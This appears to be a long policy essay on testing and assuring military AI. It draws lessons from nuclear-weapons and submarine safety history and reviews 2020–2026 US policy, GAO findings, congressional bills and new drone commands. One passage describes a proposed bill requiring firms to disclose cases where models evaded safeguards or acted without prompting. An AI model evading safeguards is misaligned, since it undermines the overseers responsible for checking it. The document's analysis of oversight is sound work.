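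Sagan at first expected the optimists to be right, but the history of the nuclear forces changed his mind, according to lecture slides on the book from UNESP, a Brazilian university. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells one of his examples, from the Cuban missile crisis. When the crisis began, Vandenberg Air Force Base in California had an Atlas missile ready for a test launch. The Air Force put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base, then went ahead with the test. Soviet observers could have taken it for the start of an attack.

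Sagan thought organizations learn badly from such events. Reporting a near-accident may damage a person's career or their unit's reputation, so people have reason to keep quiet or call it a success. Strict discipline and loyalty to the unit make this worse. Senior leaders then take the lack of bad news as proof of safety. In 1966, five years after Goldsboro, military officials were still assuring the public that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion was small enough to rule out completely.

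The optimists reply that backups exist because parts fail, and that at Goldsboro the last one held. Todd La Porte, a leading high-reliability theorist, complained that Sagan had attacked a straw man, since nobody had promised perfection. The armed forces also learned from some accidents. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule, Greenland, and the next day the Pentagon stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air.

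The accident record can't settle the argument. Weaver counts more than 35 accidents and incidents by 1960. Even if each had been a fair test, 35 accidents without a nuclear explosion would show with 95 percent confidence only that the risk was below about 8 percent per accident. Many were not fair tests, because the early bombs did not have their cores in place. How quickly the services fixed known problems is better evidence, and it gives Sagan the stronger case, because nearly 30 years after Goldsboro half the stockpile still lacked the safer design.

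Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticize both theories in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. The optimists studied carriers in peacetime, when a captain can cancel flying in bad weather, and other organizations that understood their technology almost completely. Perrow thought of safety engineering mainly as adding backups, which make a system more complicated, but engineers can also remove a hazard or simplify the design. The weak link fits this criticism of Perrow well, because it protects the bomb in fires that nobody predicted.

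### How the bomber rules decayed

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana carrying six nuclear warheads without its crew's knowledge. The Air Force was moving old cruise missiles after removing their warheads. Staff at Minot changed which missiles were to go but did not update the documents the crews worked from. Four groups in turn failed to check the missiles properly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that the officer who made the last check looked at the missiles under only one wing, which had no nuclear warheads. The bomber sat at Barksdale for nine hours before a ground crew followed the procedure and found the warheads. By then they had been missing for more than 36 hours, Senator Carl Levin said in UPI's *Lack of focus on U.S. nukes 'extreme'* (2008).

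The rules had been eroding for years. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) found that crews had begun hooking up the trailer during the first check, which was supposed to take about 45 minutes and finish before anything else started. Minot had once marked harmless missiles with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to sign for each bomber weapon by serial number when they handed it over. Some people thought they could "verify" without looking.

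The Board traced the decline to the end of the Cold War. In 1992 the Air Force abolished SAC and divided its forces among three commands with other priorities. The rank of the most senior official who worked mainly on nuclear weapons fell almost everywhere:

| Organization | 1990 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Command for nuclear operations | Four-star general | Colonel |
| Joint Staff | Two-star officer | Colonel |
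| Air Force headquarters staff | Two-star general | Colonel |
| Navy headquarters staff | One-star admiral | Mid-level civilian |

Bomber crews estimated that they spent 5 to 20 percent of their time on the nuclear mission. The responsible command had stopped nuclear readiness inspections for three years in the 1990s. In 1995, 1998 and 2006, expert panels warned of the decline, but their warnings had little lasting effect.

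The Navy's nuclear missile office maintained its safety practices better. It had kept the same narrow job since 1957 and was still led by an admiral. The Air Force's land-based missile crews also kept the signed handovers that the bomber crews had dropped. All three groups had gone through the end of the Cold War, so that alone does not explain the difference. But the missile force had problems too. In 2006 the Air Force mistakenly shipped missile parts to Taiwan, and in 2008 a fire in a Wyoming silo went unnoticed for five days.

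After dismissing the Air Force's top leaders over the Taiwan and Minot errors, Gates appointed an outside panel. Its chairman, James Schlesinger, said in Government Executive's *Panel recommends major changes to Air Force structure* (2008) that the erosion "had gone much further than we anticipated". The Air Force then created a new command for nuclear bombers and missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticizes Schlesinger's panel for drifting into promoting nuclear weapons. The criticism has some merit, but a safety rule may need supporters who value the mission for other reasons. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* describes a follow-up review that found progress three and a half years after the Minot flight and also recommended fewer inspections.

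### A shock to start the rules and insiders to keep them

Posen's theory is about how change starts, and Rosen's is mostly about how it lasts. They can be combined into one hypothesis: an outside shock or order starts a safety regime, and careers and authority inside the organization preserve it. The cases fit fairly well:

| Rules | What started them | Who had reason to keep them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
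| Submarine safety program | Loss of the *Thresher* | Engineers and auditors inside the Navy | Slipped by the 1980s, then recovered |
| Limits on accidental explosions | Accidents and a civilian official's letter | Sandia's safety department | Still in force, but slow to reach old weapons |
| Minuteman locks | Civilian pressure | Nobody obvious in SAC | Defeated, if Blair is right |
| Bomber handling rules | Cold War alert under SAC | SAC until 1992, then no headquarters above the bases | Decayed by 2007 |

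The word "outside" in the hypothesis is too strong, because the *Thresher* was a Navy submarine and the Navy itself wrote the rules that followed its loss. A shock may not be necessary, since Admiral Hyman Rickover imposed strict standards on the Navy's reactors from the beginning, without a reactor disaster to prompt him. A shock also isn't enough, since the identification fault was still unresolved more than a year after the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq.

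Authority seems to matter more than career prospects. In 1998 a Defense Science Board panel found that people in both the Navy and the Air Force thought a nuclear career had become less promising, yet the Navy's missile office stayed effective. It still had a senior officer with no other job, which the bomber force had lost. Sandia's safety engineers were outside the armed forces and had no military careers.

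Strategic Air Command (SAC) is the hardest case for the hypothesis. It had plenty of generals, career paths and discipline, and it apparently used them to get around the locks. Members of a service preserve the rules that fit what they think their job is. Submariners want to come home, so many of them had reason to support SUBSAFE. SAC's officers thought their job was to be able to launch, and the locks got in the way. A civilian who orders AI assurance should therefore expect it to last only if some office inside the service gains from enforcing it, and should keep checking even then.

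### Where the comparison with AI fails

Submarines and warheads keep the same basic design for decades. When a mechanic replaces one valve, the Navy can recertify the work around it without rechecking the rest. Retraining an AI model doesn't confine the changes to a small part that can be rechecked separately. A service might do better to draw its certification boundary around the steps between the model's recommendation and the weapon, which it could keep stable while the models change. The Navy has extended SUBSAFE to submarines with computerized steering, so software alone does not rule out this kind of certification.

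AI models also differ from submarines and warheads in number. The Navy can audit each submarine, and the Air Force can give every warhead a serial number, although it still lost track of six. A command can run thousands of copies of a model. One certification could cover all the identical copies, saving a great deal of work, but any fault the testers missed would also be in every copy.

Nuclear engineers also work with physics they can measure. A part that melts at a certain temperature today will do so in 20 years, and a fire is not an adversary trying to guess the arming code. Nobody has found similar laws that predict a language model's failures. The contrast has limits, because engineers in the 1950s also believed they understood their switches and learned in the burned board room that they did not. But they could rely on what they learned there for the next design.

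Finally, everyone agrees when a submarine has sunk. The Pentagon also defines a nuclear weapon accident, which covers events such as the burning or loss of a weapon, though the 2008 silo fire did not count because the warhead was unharmed. AI accidents have no comparably clear definition. When a strike that a model recommended hits the wrong building, the service could record an AI failure, a human error, bad intelligence, or nothing at all. Until it decides which of these counts as an AI accident, it cannot compare losses before and after a new rule the way the Navy did with its submarines.

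## Civilian direction of military AI assurance in the United States

Civilians wrote most of the American rules on testing military AI, so US policy since 2020 is a fair test of Posen's theory. Posen would expect civilians to intervene as a threat grows, and officials of both parties have cited China's progress in AI as a reason to act. But they have drawn different conclusions about testing. Until 2024 the Pentagon's civilian leaders mostly added assurance rules, and since 2025 they have mostly removed obstacles to faster fielding.

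### Principles, a plan and a directive

In February 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles requiring military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The reliability principle committed the Pentagon to testing AI systems for their defined uses throughout their lives. The governability principle required that people be able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Esper took the principles from the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel led by former Google head Eric Schmidt. Many of the experts on this subject were in the technology industry, whereas Posen expected civilians to find their experts among dissident officers.

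The principles assigned no tasks, but the Pentagon's 2022 responsible AI plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort, such as developing tools and processes, and assigned them to particular offices. According to GAO, one of the first efforts the services and other components finished was naming or hiring people to lead on responsible AI. Because components had to staff their own share of the work, progress depended on how much priority each gave it.

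Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, is stronger because it lets officials refuse approval. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Its strictest rules concern weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Developers have to test such a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and show that it is robust enough to keep failures rare and limit their damage. If machine learning later changes how the weapon operates, they have to test it again, because the earlier results may no longer hold.

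Most weapons of this kind also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs review them both times. The under secretary for research joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

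This gives civilians real control, but much military AI falls outside it. A language model that proposes targets to an officer does not attack anything itself, so Central Command's use of Claude against Iran probably did not need this approval. The boundary is also disputed. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon does not publish the reviewers' decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever stopped a weapon that a service wanted.

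### The turn to speed

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 military and civilian staff to 46. He said a review had found redundant work there and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The 1983 law that created the office does not set its staff size. The next year the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

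Hegseth had a point about overlap, since the services' own test agencies run the trials. But the central office exists to check those agencies' plans and results, because each agency belongs to a service that may badly want the weapon to pass.

In August 2025 the Pentagon also changed its central AI office to report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. This partly recreates the arrangement that reformers attacked in 1983, when the head of testing worked for the official who was developing the weapons. The AI office already had a similar conflict, because it both promotes AI and oversees its responsible use.

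The January 2026 strategy went further than these reorganizations. Besides the 30-day target for fielding new models and the board that can waive non-statutory rules, it told officials to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". It also changed what the Pentagon means by responsible AI. In 2022 the term was mainly about trust, testing and ethics, but GAO reports that it now covers using models free from company policies that might limit lawful military applications.

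The Pentagon was already adopting AI quickly. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies in 2025, then announced a generative AI tool for millions of troops, civilian employees and contractors. In May 2026 it reached agreements with eight companies to put their models on classified networks.

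### The case for moving fast

The case for acceleration is stronger than its slogans suggest. Officials told DefenseScoop that American forces need AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. The White House says rivals are fielding military AI with little regard for human oversight. If that is true, American restraint would not make the battlefield safer for civilians. The existing rules were also a poor fit for generative AI. A service that waited for the 2024 test manual to cover it would have gone without language models indefinitely.

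Testers also tend to overlook the old model's risks. Suppose a command's current model gets two targets in 100 wrong and a replacement would get one wrong. If the command handles 1,000 targets a day, each day of testing the replacement results in ten additional errors, or 900 over 90 days.

The danger is a hidden fault. Suppose there is a probability p that the replacement in fact gets ten targets in 100 wrong, and that nobody would notice for 90 days. Compared with the old model, it would then add 80 errors a day. Fielding it at once still produces fewer errors on average if

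10 × (1 − p) > 80 × p, so p < 1/9, or about 11%

If a commander expects fewer than one in nine new models to have a fault that bad, it is therefore better to field a new model immediately than to wait 90 days for a test. But a short test can be better than either. If p is 5 percent, fielding immediately avoids an average of 495 errors over the 90 days. A test that reliably catches the fault avoids an average of 760 if it takes ten days and 570 if it takes the full 30.

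These numbers are invented, and a subtler fault would take longer to find. Still, they suggest that useful testing can fit within a 30-day target if the Pentagon has enough testers, which makes Hegseth's staff cuts harder to defend than his deadline.

### What the June 2026 memorandum orders

President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in national security, on June 5, 2026. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Several of its orders bear on assurance, and most came with a deadline of 90 or 120 days:

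| Order | Who has to carry it out | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Update directive 3000.09, then review it every year | Secretary of War | September 3 |
| Write a policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | September 3 |
| Plan for more computing power, including an AI test range | The president's science adviser and the budget director | September 3 |
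| Write a strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War and director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | October 3 |
| Submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and Director of National Intelligence | October 3 |
| Train staff in AI's capabilities and limitations | Director of National Intelligence and Secretary of War | October 3 |

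Section 5 of the memorandum names the officials who must write the assurance strategy and the testing methods, and sets a deadline. But it assigns no one to check whether a service uses those methods, or to reject a system that fails. Kane and Chaudhry's complaint that the memorandum names no responsible office is therefore only half right. The memorandum also does not mention the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who has the most legal independence of any Pentagon tester.

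The memorandum directs no money to assurance, as critics also complain, but only Congress can appropriate funds. The test range and the research on making AI reliable both depend on "the availability of appropriations". Trump could still have used the memorandum to tell agencies to ask Congress for assurance money in their next budget requests, but he did not.

The memorandum's broad use of "assurance" creates a less obvious problem. Besides technical properties such as reliability, it calls for contracts to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's approval. That demand followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on how the military could use Claude. It concerns who controls the supply of AI, so a system can meet it fully and still pick the wrong targets. The demand could still help testers, because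 a company's request for approval to change a model may alert them that their old results no longer apply.

The NSA specializes in codes and computer security, and the assurance strategy it is helping to write is meant to protect "the confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI systems. This might stop an enemy from corrupting a targeting model, but it will not show how often an uncorrupted model mistakes a school for a barracks. The standard testing methods could cover such errors, depending on how the people writing them interpret the order.

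The memorandum also removed rules before their replacements were ready. The Biden administration's 2024 framework required national security agencies to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions and monitor it during use. Trump's memorandum rescinded that guidance immediately and allowed 90 days for a new governance policy. The Pentagon's own rules, such as directive 3000.09, stayed in force in the meantime. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, mainly criticizes the memorandum over civil liberties, but "removing guardrails" also fairly describes what happened to testing between June and September.

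No revision of directive 3000.09 seems to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon did finish other AI documents in that period. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on writing software with AI took effect on September 8.

It is unclear whether the officials submitted the testing methods by the October deadline. They only had to submit them for White House review, with publication to follow "where appropriate". Parts may be classified, so the methods could exist without anyone outside the government having seen them.

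If the orders do lead to binding rules, they may do so through contracts. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to turn all four pillars into requirements for their suppliers. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. In principle that could apply to a company whose models keep failing tests, though officials can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time.

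### What GAO found inside the Pentagon

GAO reported on October 14, 2026, that 29 of the 2022 plan's 64 lines of effort were still unfinished in April 2026, nearly four years after the plan began (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*). At the same average pace, the Pentagon would complete the rest around the middle of 2029.

It may not manage that pace. Officials thought the responsible AI division was unlikely to fill its seven vacancies while the Pentagon was restructuring the AI office. The working council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter to define its responsibilities or how often it should meet.

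The council's lapse began before the current administration took office, so the turn to speed cannot fully explain it. Officials told GAO they had other priorities, including a set of tools for generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their work under the 2022 plan during the lapse, and Air Force officials struggled to learn from other components while building their own oversight.

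GAO also asked ten components, including all the services, about one AI project each. Nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. The answers about the projects themselves were less reassuring:

- Four components said that none of the requirements for their project matched the Pentagon's responsible AI priorities.
- Four had not identified any operational risks.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment.

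The Marine Corps said it could not get the responsible AI tools on classified networks, where much targeting work takes place. The Air Force complained that companies would not reveal enough about their models' data and design.

Ten projects are too few to represent the 378 that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, as GAO warned. The survey was also done in the summer of 2025, too early to show the effects of the January strategy. It does show that assurance was patchy before Hegseth called for speed. Creating a committee is much easier than writing a requirement that an engineer can test against.

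GAO recommended a charter for the council and a solution to the staffing problem. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email, but neither would give the responsible AI division the power to refuse a system.

### Testing and incident reports in Congress

Congress could do more, because the Pentagon's waiver board cannot set aside a statute. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for military AI and autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defense bill. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely followed a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

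The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would write directive 3000.09's review process into law and add testing criteria. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that the systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Operators would need a way to intervene or shut a system down, and systems would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, which investigators could use to reconstruct a bad strike.

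The draft would also create a repository for reports of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Officials would have to decide what counts as an AI incident. Including near misses is sensible, since they can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. But Sagan's research on nuclear weapons suggests that units will hide near misses if reporting them can hurt someone's career.

The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House Armed Services Committee's bill also includes a repository, but the House committee describes it as a catalog of test facilities that the services could use. Such a catalog might speed up testing but would not record what went wrong.

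A separate Senate bill by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would require companies to report problems themselves. Vincent reports that it would cover firms with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have 72 hours to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model. They would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model within seven days of determining that it was serious. They would also have to disclose past cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted without prompting.

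The two bills would catch different failures, so neither could fully replace the other. A company can see how its model behaves in the laboratory but may learn little about what happens on a classified military network. Soldiers see a model's bad recommendations but cannot inspect its inner workings.

Disputes unrelated to AI delayed the defense bill. In July, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version because of the war in Iran. The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, with a disputed voting bill attached (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include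 protections in the final text. Congress had still not finished the bill in early December, so the AI provisions could still change or be dropped.

### Which way civilians have pushed

Civilian intervention since 2025 has pushed mainly toward faster fielding, and the five degrees of adoption show where it has cost assurance the most:

| Degree | 2020–24 | 2025 to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | Ethical principles and the responsible AI plan | Assurance is a pillar of NSPM-11, but the January strategy puts speed first |
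| Binding requirement | Directive 3000.09 and the 2024 test manual | The directive is under revision, and a board can waive non-statutory rules |
| Staffed office able to refuse | Senior review, for autonomous weapons only | Review remains, but the operational test office lost half its staff |
| Career field | None | None |
| Doctrine and exercises | Little direct civilian direction | NSPM-11 orders training in AI's limitations |

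The clearest loss is that the operational test office, which never had a veto, now has half as many staff to find faults. The binding rules have held up better, at least as written. Nobody has shown that the waiver board has waived a testing requirement, but program managers have a reason to ask for a waiver now that the board exists.

The earlier administrations also did not get far beyond the second degree. They wrote principles, plans and one strong directive, then left much of the work unstaffed. Civilians have barely started on careers. A service would struggle to promote AI testers fairly without knowing who they are. In 2024 the Pentagon planned to label the jobs in its AI workforce by September 2026, but told GAO that it needed more money to follow GAO's advice in full.

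The training order and the Senate committee's proposal for a robotics command responsible for doctrine might both eventually affect doctrine. However, the Pentagon is already setting up AutoWarCom, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Posen's theory predicts the timing roughly correctly, since civilians who feared a rival did intervene in the details of military AI. But Posen describes politicians forcing change on reluctant officers, whereas Hegseth and Trump weakened rules written mostly by other civilians, in Congress and in earlier administrations. Avant's account of divided control fits this better. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between Congress and the Pentagon. A service can currently find support in one or the other, whether it dislikes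 testing or wants more of it.

The Senate committee's text would be the largest step American civilians have taken toward assurance, because it would prevent the waiver board from waiving the testing and review of autonomous weapons. It would also assign much of that work to the operational test office, which would need its staff back to do it.

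## What the services themselves are doing about AI

Civilians can order tests, but the services decide who learns to run them, whether those people get promoted, and what a headquarters does when a model goes wrong. The services' most visible changes in the autumn of 2026 concerned drones and other unmanned systems. They are a useful test of Rosen's theory because the Pentagon set out to create a new command and new careers at the same time.

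### A command with service-like authorities

Hegseth announced AutoWarCom on September 30 in a speech to junior officers and enlisted leaders at Quantico, Virginia. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he promised the command "service-like authorities". Unlike most combatant commands, AutoWarCom would apparently train and equip some of its own forces.

A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the new command. Its leaders are Owen West, on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer. On November 30 they issued a one-page memo with these target dates, according to Vincent:

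| Target date | Task |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on robotics career fields |
| December 31, 2026 | Consult Congress on buying powers and service-like authorities |
| January 7, 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| October 1, 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

The memo also announced that the command's mission had been approved. AutoWarCom is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", to "operationalize adaptation", and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the drones cost the United States. The mission, as Vincent quotes it, includes neither testing nor reliability.

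A new unified command requires legislation, so a service that dislikes the plan has a reason to lobby Congress, as Avant would expect. West and Strasiser seem to have anticipated this, since they add in their memo that if Congress does not act, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

Each service will also set up its own component of AutoWarCom, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Army started the day after the speech. Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, describes an October 1 memo that told the Army's vice chief to establish a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. The Army is converting an existing headquarters for the purpose, as Myers (2026), in *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy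 Command*, reports under a slightly different name. (US Southern Command has had a separate Autonomous Warfare Command of its own since April, according to SOUTHCOM (2026).)

### The office that can halt a drone

Three months before the speech, on June 29, Hegseth signed the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The memo put one manager in charge of most unmanned systems and their AI software. The manager sets safety certification standards, oversees operational tests, and decides when a system is ready for mass production. The manager can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows, and must report test results to the deputy secretary every quarter.

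This is more power than the Pentagon's responsible AI office has, since that office cannot refuse anything. But the manager also directs the purchase of the same systems and approves their move from one development stage to the next. Under the memo, the manager is the "primary" technical authority for unmanned systems but is not independent of the programs. The arrangement is closer to the Bureau of Ordnance's control of the Mark 14 torpedo than to the Navy's submarine safety program, which splits these powers among three offices.

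The memo also tells the rest of the Pentagon that "speed of execution is paramount". It lists ten functions for which the manager must start hiring within 30 days. These include legal advice, communications and travel, but not testing. The memo orders the services to support the work, so the manager may be counting on them to supply testers. But the manager can make little use of the power to halt fielding if nobody on their own staff can read a test report critically.

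In September, Hegseth announced that West and Strasiser would run this office and that it would lead Project Agincourt, according to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026). The two people who must have a command working by October 2027 are therefore also the ones who can stop its drones. Strasiser is unusually well prepared for the second job because he has a combat record and was the first enlisted SEAL to graduate from the Navy's Test Pilot School, where he trained in testing. In Rosen's theory, a sponsor needs this kind of credibility, but also enough rank to shape officers' careers, which Strasiser, a senior chief, does not have.

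The June memo covers software for unmanned systems, but a language model that proposes targets to a headquarters is probably outside the manager's control. AI assurance may matter most for models of this kind.

The Senate Armed Services Committee would place some testing in the new command. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) reports that the committee's draft of the defense bill includes "special test and evaluation authorities". That could mean extra testers or freedom from the usual testing rules, which would have opposite effects. The draft also gives the command responsibility for doctrine, according to the Arms Control Association, so the command could use its manuals to teach operators what to do when a drone's software fails. A committee staffer expected the command to hand the job of raising unmanned forces back to the services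 eventually. The services would then need to offer career paths to any testers the command had trained.

### Careers that stop below general

The Army's newest unmanned specialty is the robotics technician. Slayton (2026), in *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space*, reports that the first ten graduated on October 2 after a 19-week course at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. They learned to write code, operate drones and defend against them, and build systems that navigate without satellite signals. For the final exercise, they designed, printed and programmed a robot in field conditions.

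The course must involve some testing, since anyone who builds a robot in the field has to find out whether it works. But learning to make your own machine work is different from learning to judge whether someone else's will keep working. Fletcher (2026), in *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*, describes the technicians as experts who will advise commanders on how best to use autonomous systems. Good advice would include when not to use one. Spending just a week of the course on finding faults in unfamiliar software would help prepare technicians to give that advice.

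In *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation* (Tucker, 2026), the Special Forces' training chief describes the technicians' work as constant adaptation. This fits what cultural theorists would expect of special operations troops, who pride themselves on improvising. Such adaptation can both help and hinder assurance. A technician who rewrites a drone's software may fix a fault that the test agency missed, but the agency's results then no longer fully apply. The Army could keep most of the benefit by having technicians log each change and rerun a short set of standard trials.

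On October 1 the Army's acting secretary ordered positions for robotics technicians in "all applicable Army units". Back-to-back classes of ten would produce about 27 technicians a year, so the Army will need much larger classes.

Under Rosen's theory, the new robotics careers have a more serious limit, because they will give the services skilled people but do not lead to command of a service. The robotics technicians are warrant officers, technical specialists who rank below lieutenants and do not become generals unless they switch to a different kind of commission. *Del Toro dubs robotics specialists next step in 'truly hybrid' fleet* (Correll, 2024) describes the Navy's equivalent, which is a job for enlisted sailors. Hegseth said in September that the military needed "career paths for a new generation of autonomous warfighters", and the order planned for December 4 could create some for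 officers. If it doesn't, the new specialists will be in much the same position as drone pilots before 2010, useful but led by people from other branches.

Hegseth plans to cut the number of generals and admirals by 20 percent, according to AP's *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* (2026). With fewer posts available, established branches will defend theirs harder. A Secretary could reserve some of the remaining posts for a new specialty, as Congress reserved carrier commands for aviators.

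### Faster ways to get senior people

A lieutenant who entered a new specialty in 2027 and rose at the carrier aviators' pace would reach high command around 2050. A service that replaced its language model every three months would go through about 90 models by then, so assurance needs a faster route than waiting for such officers to be promoted.

In *Joint Innovation*, two serving officers, Moulton and Pusillo (2025), turn Rosen's reading of British air defense into practical advice for their colleagues. They complain that the military has no path for officers who think unconventionally, and they propose a joint office to manage such officers and a school to train them early in their careers. Pusillo works at the Special Warfare Center, which also trains the robotics technicians, so the idea has at least one supporter close to a new specialty. But officers trained that early would still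 be decades from high command, and officers rewarded for new ideas have no particular reason to look for faults in those ideas.

Reclassifying people is much quicker. On October 1 the Army moved more than 600 soldiers from various fields into a new specialty in space operations. The services' test agencies already employ people who run trials, and a service could create a specialty for the ones who work on AI just as fast. This would make them easier to count, assign and compare at promotion boards, but it would not make any of them senior.

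A service could use lateral entry, which means bringing in outsiders at high rank, to make an experienced test engineer a colonel. The Pentagon already does something similar for technology. West, a Marine veteran, used to trade energy at Goldman Sachs, and Hegseth chose Elon Musk, the defense entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich to direct a 120-day study of future warfare. Rosen would object that officers ignore outsiders who have not shared their careers. A test engineer might do better with a combat officer as an equal partner than alone. Hegseth set up a similar partnership in Project Agincourt, where West handles resources and scale and Strasiser handles the realities of combat.

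The remaining option is a short assurance course for senior officers, modeled on Moffett's observer course. NSPM-11's training order could support such a course, though the 19 weeks of training that technicians receive would be too long for most colonels.

### Competition for $54 billion

The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request proposed about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group, up from about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). Hegseth's June memo put this group under the new manager, who can also direct changes to the services' own budgets for unmanned systems. A service that wants to influence how the money is spent has good reason to build a strong component of AutoWarCom.

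The theory of interservice rivalry would predict the Army's quick start. So would Posen's theory, since Hegseth told every service to set up a component and the Army obeyed. Later behavior should distinguish the two explanations, because a service that is only obeying will build what the order requires, while a competing one will offer to do more, including work that belongs to someone else.

The reaction from the Air Force's supporters looks more like rivalry. The Air & Space Forces Association, which advocates for both services but is independent of them, urged senators to drop the proposed command (AFA 2026). Its leaders argued that unmanned aircraft should be developed alongside other aircraft. In 2007 the Air Force had argued the reverse about larger drones, which it wanted to manage for all the services. Both positions would leave the Air Force with more control. The association's case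 still has merit. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general at its research institute, warned that a separate command could cut AI systems off from the commanders "responsible for the outcome of the fight". The same danger applies to testing, because a drone that passes its trials alone may fail when it shares a radio network with crewed aircraft.

None of this competition is about assurance yet. One percent of the $54 billion, or $540 million, would be more than twice the group's previous budget and might be enough to start a similar competition over test ranges.

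### Whether assurance wins wars

Rosen's theory requires a theory of victory, and the best candidate for AI assurance runs as follows:

1. A model that nobody has tested properly will fail unexpectedly or lose its users' trust.
2. Troops bypass systems they do not trust.
3. Testing therefore gives a commander more force that people will actually use.

Kane and Chaudhry make a version of this argument. The 2026 campaign against Iran, which they also describe, fits it poorly because staffs there used AI very heavily. Central Command's 1,000 targets on the first day more than doubled the operational tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 342 a day. They also cite 5,000 targets in one day for Maven, the targeting program.

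These figures don't include the number of wrong targets, which investigators could work out only by establishing what each strike hit. Heavy use is therefore no evidence of whether the model was reliable.

Kane and Chaudhry also warn that users may defer too readily to fluent models. This further weakens the premise about trust, because an untested model may then get too much trust rather than too little. Both claims could be true if people trust a model until it fails visibly and then abandon it, as submariners did with the magnetic exploder.

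Whether people stop using a system they distrust depends on whether they have an alternative. Submariners who distrusted the magnetic exploder could switch to the contact exploder. Predator crews kept flying a drone that had failed its operational test because nothing else could watch a road all day. A staff that has to produce 1,000 targets in a day cannot do so by hand, so it may keep using a model it doubts.

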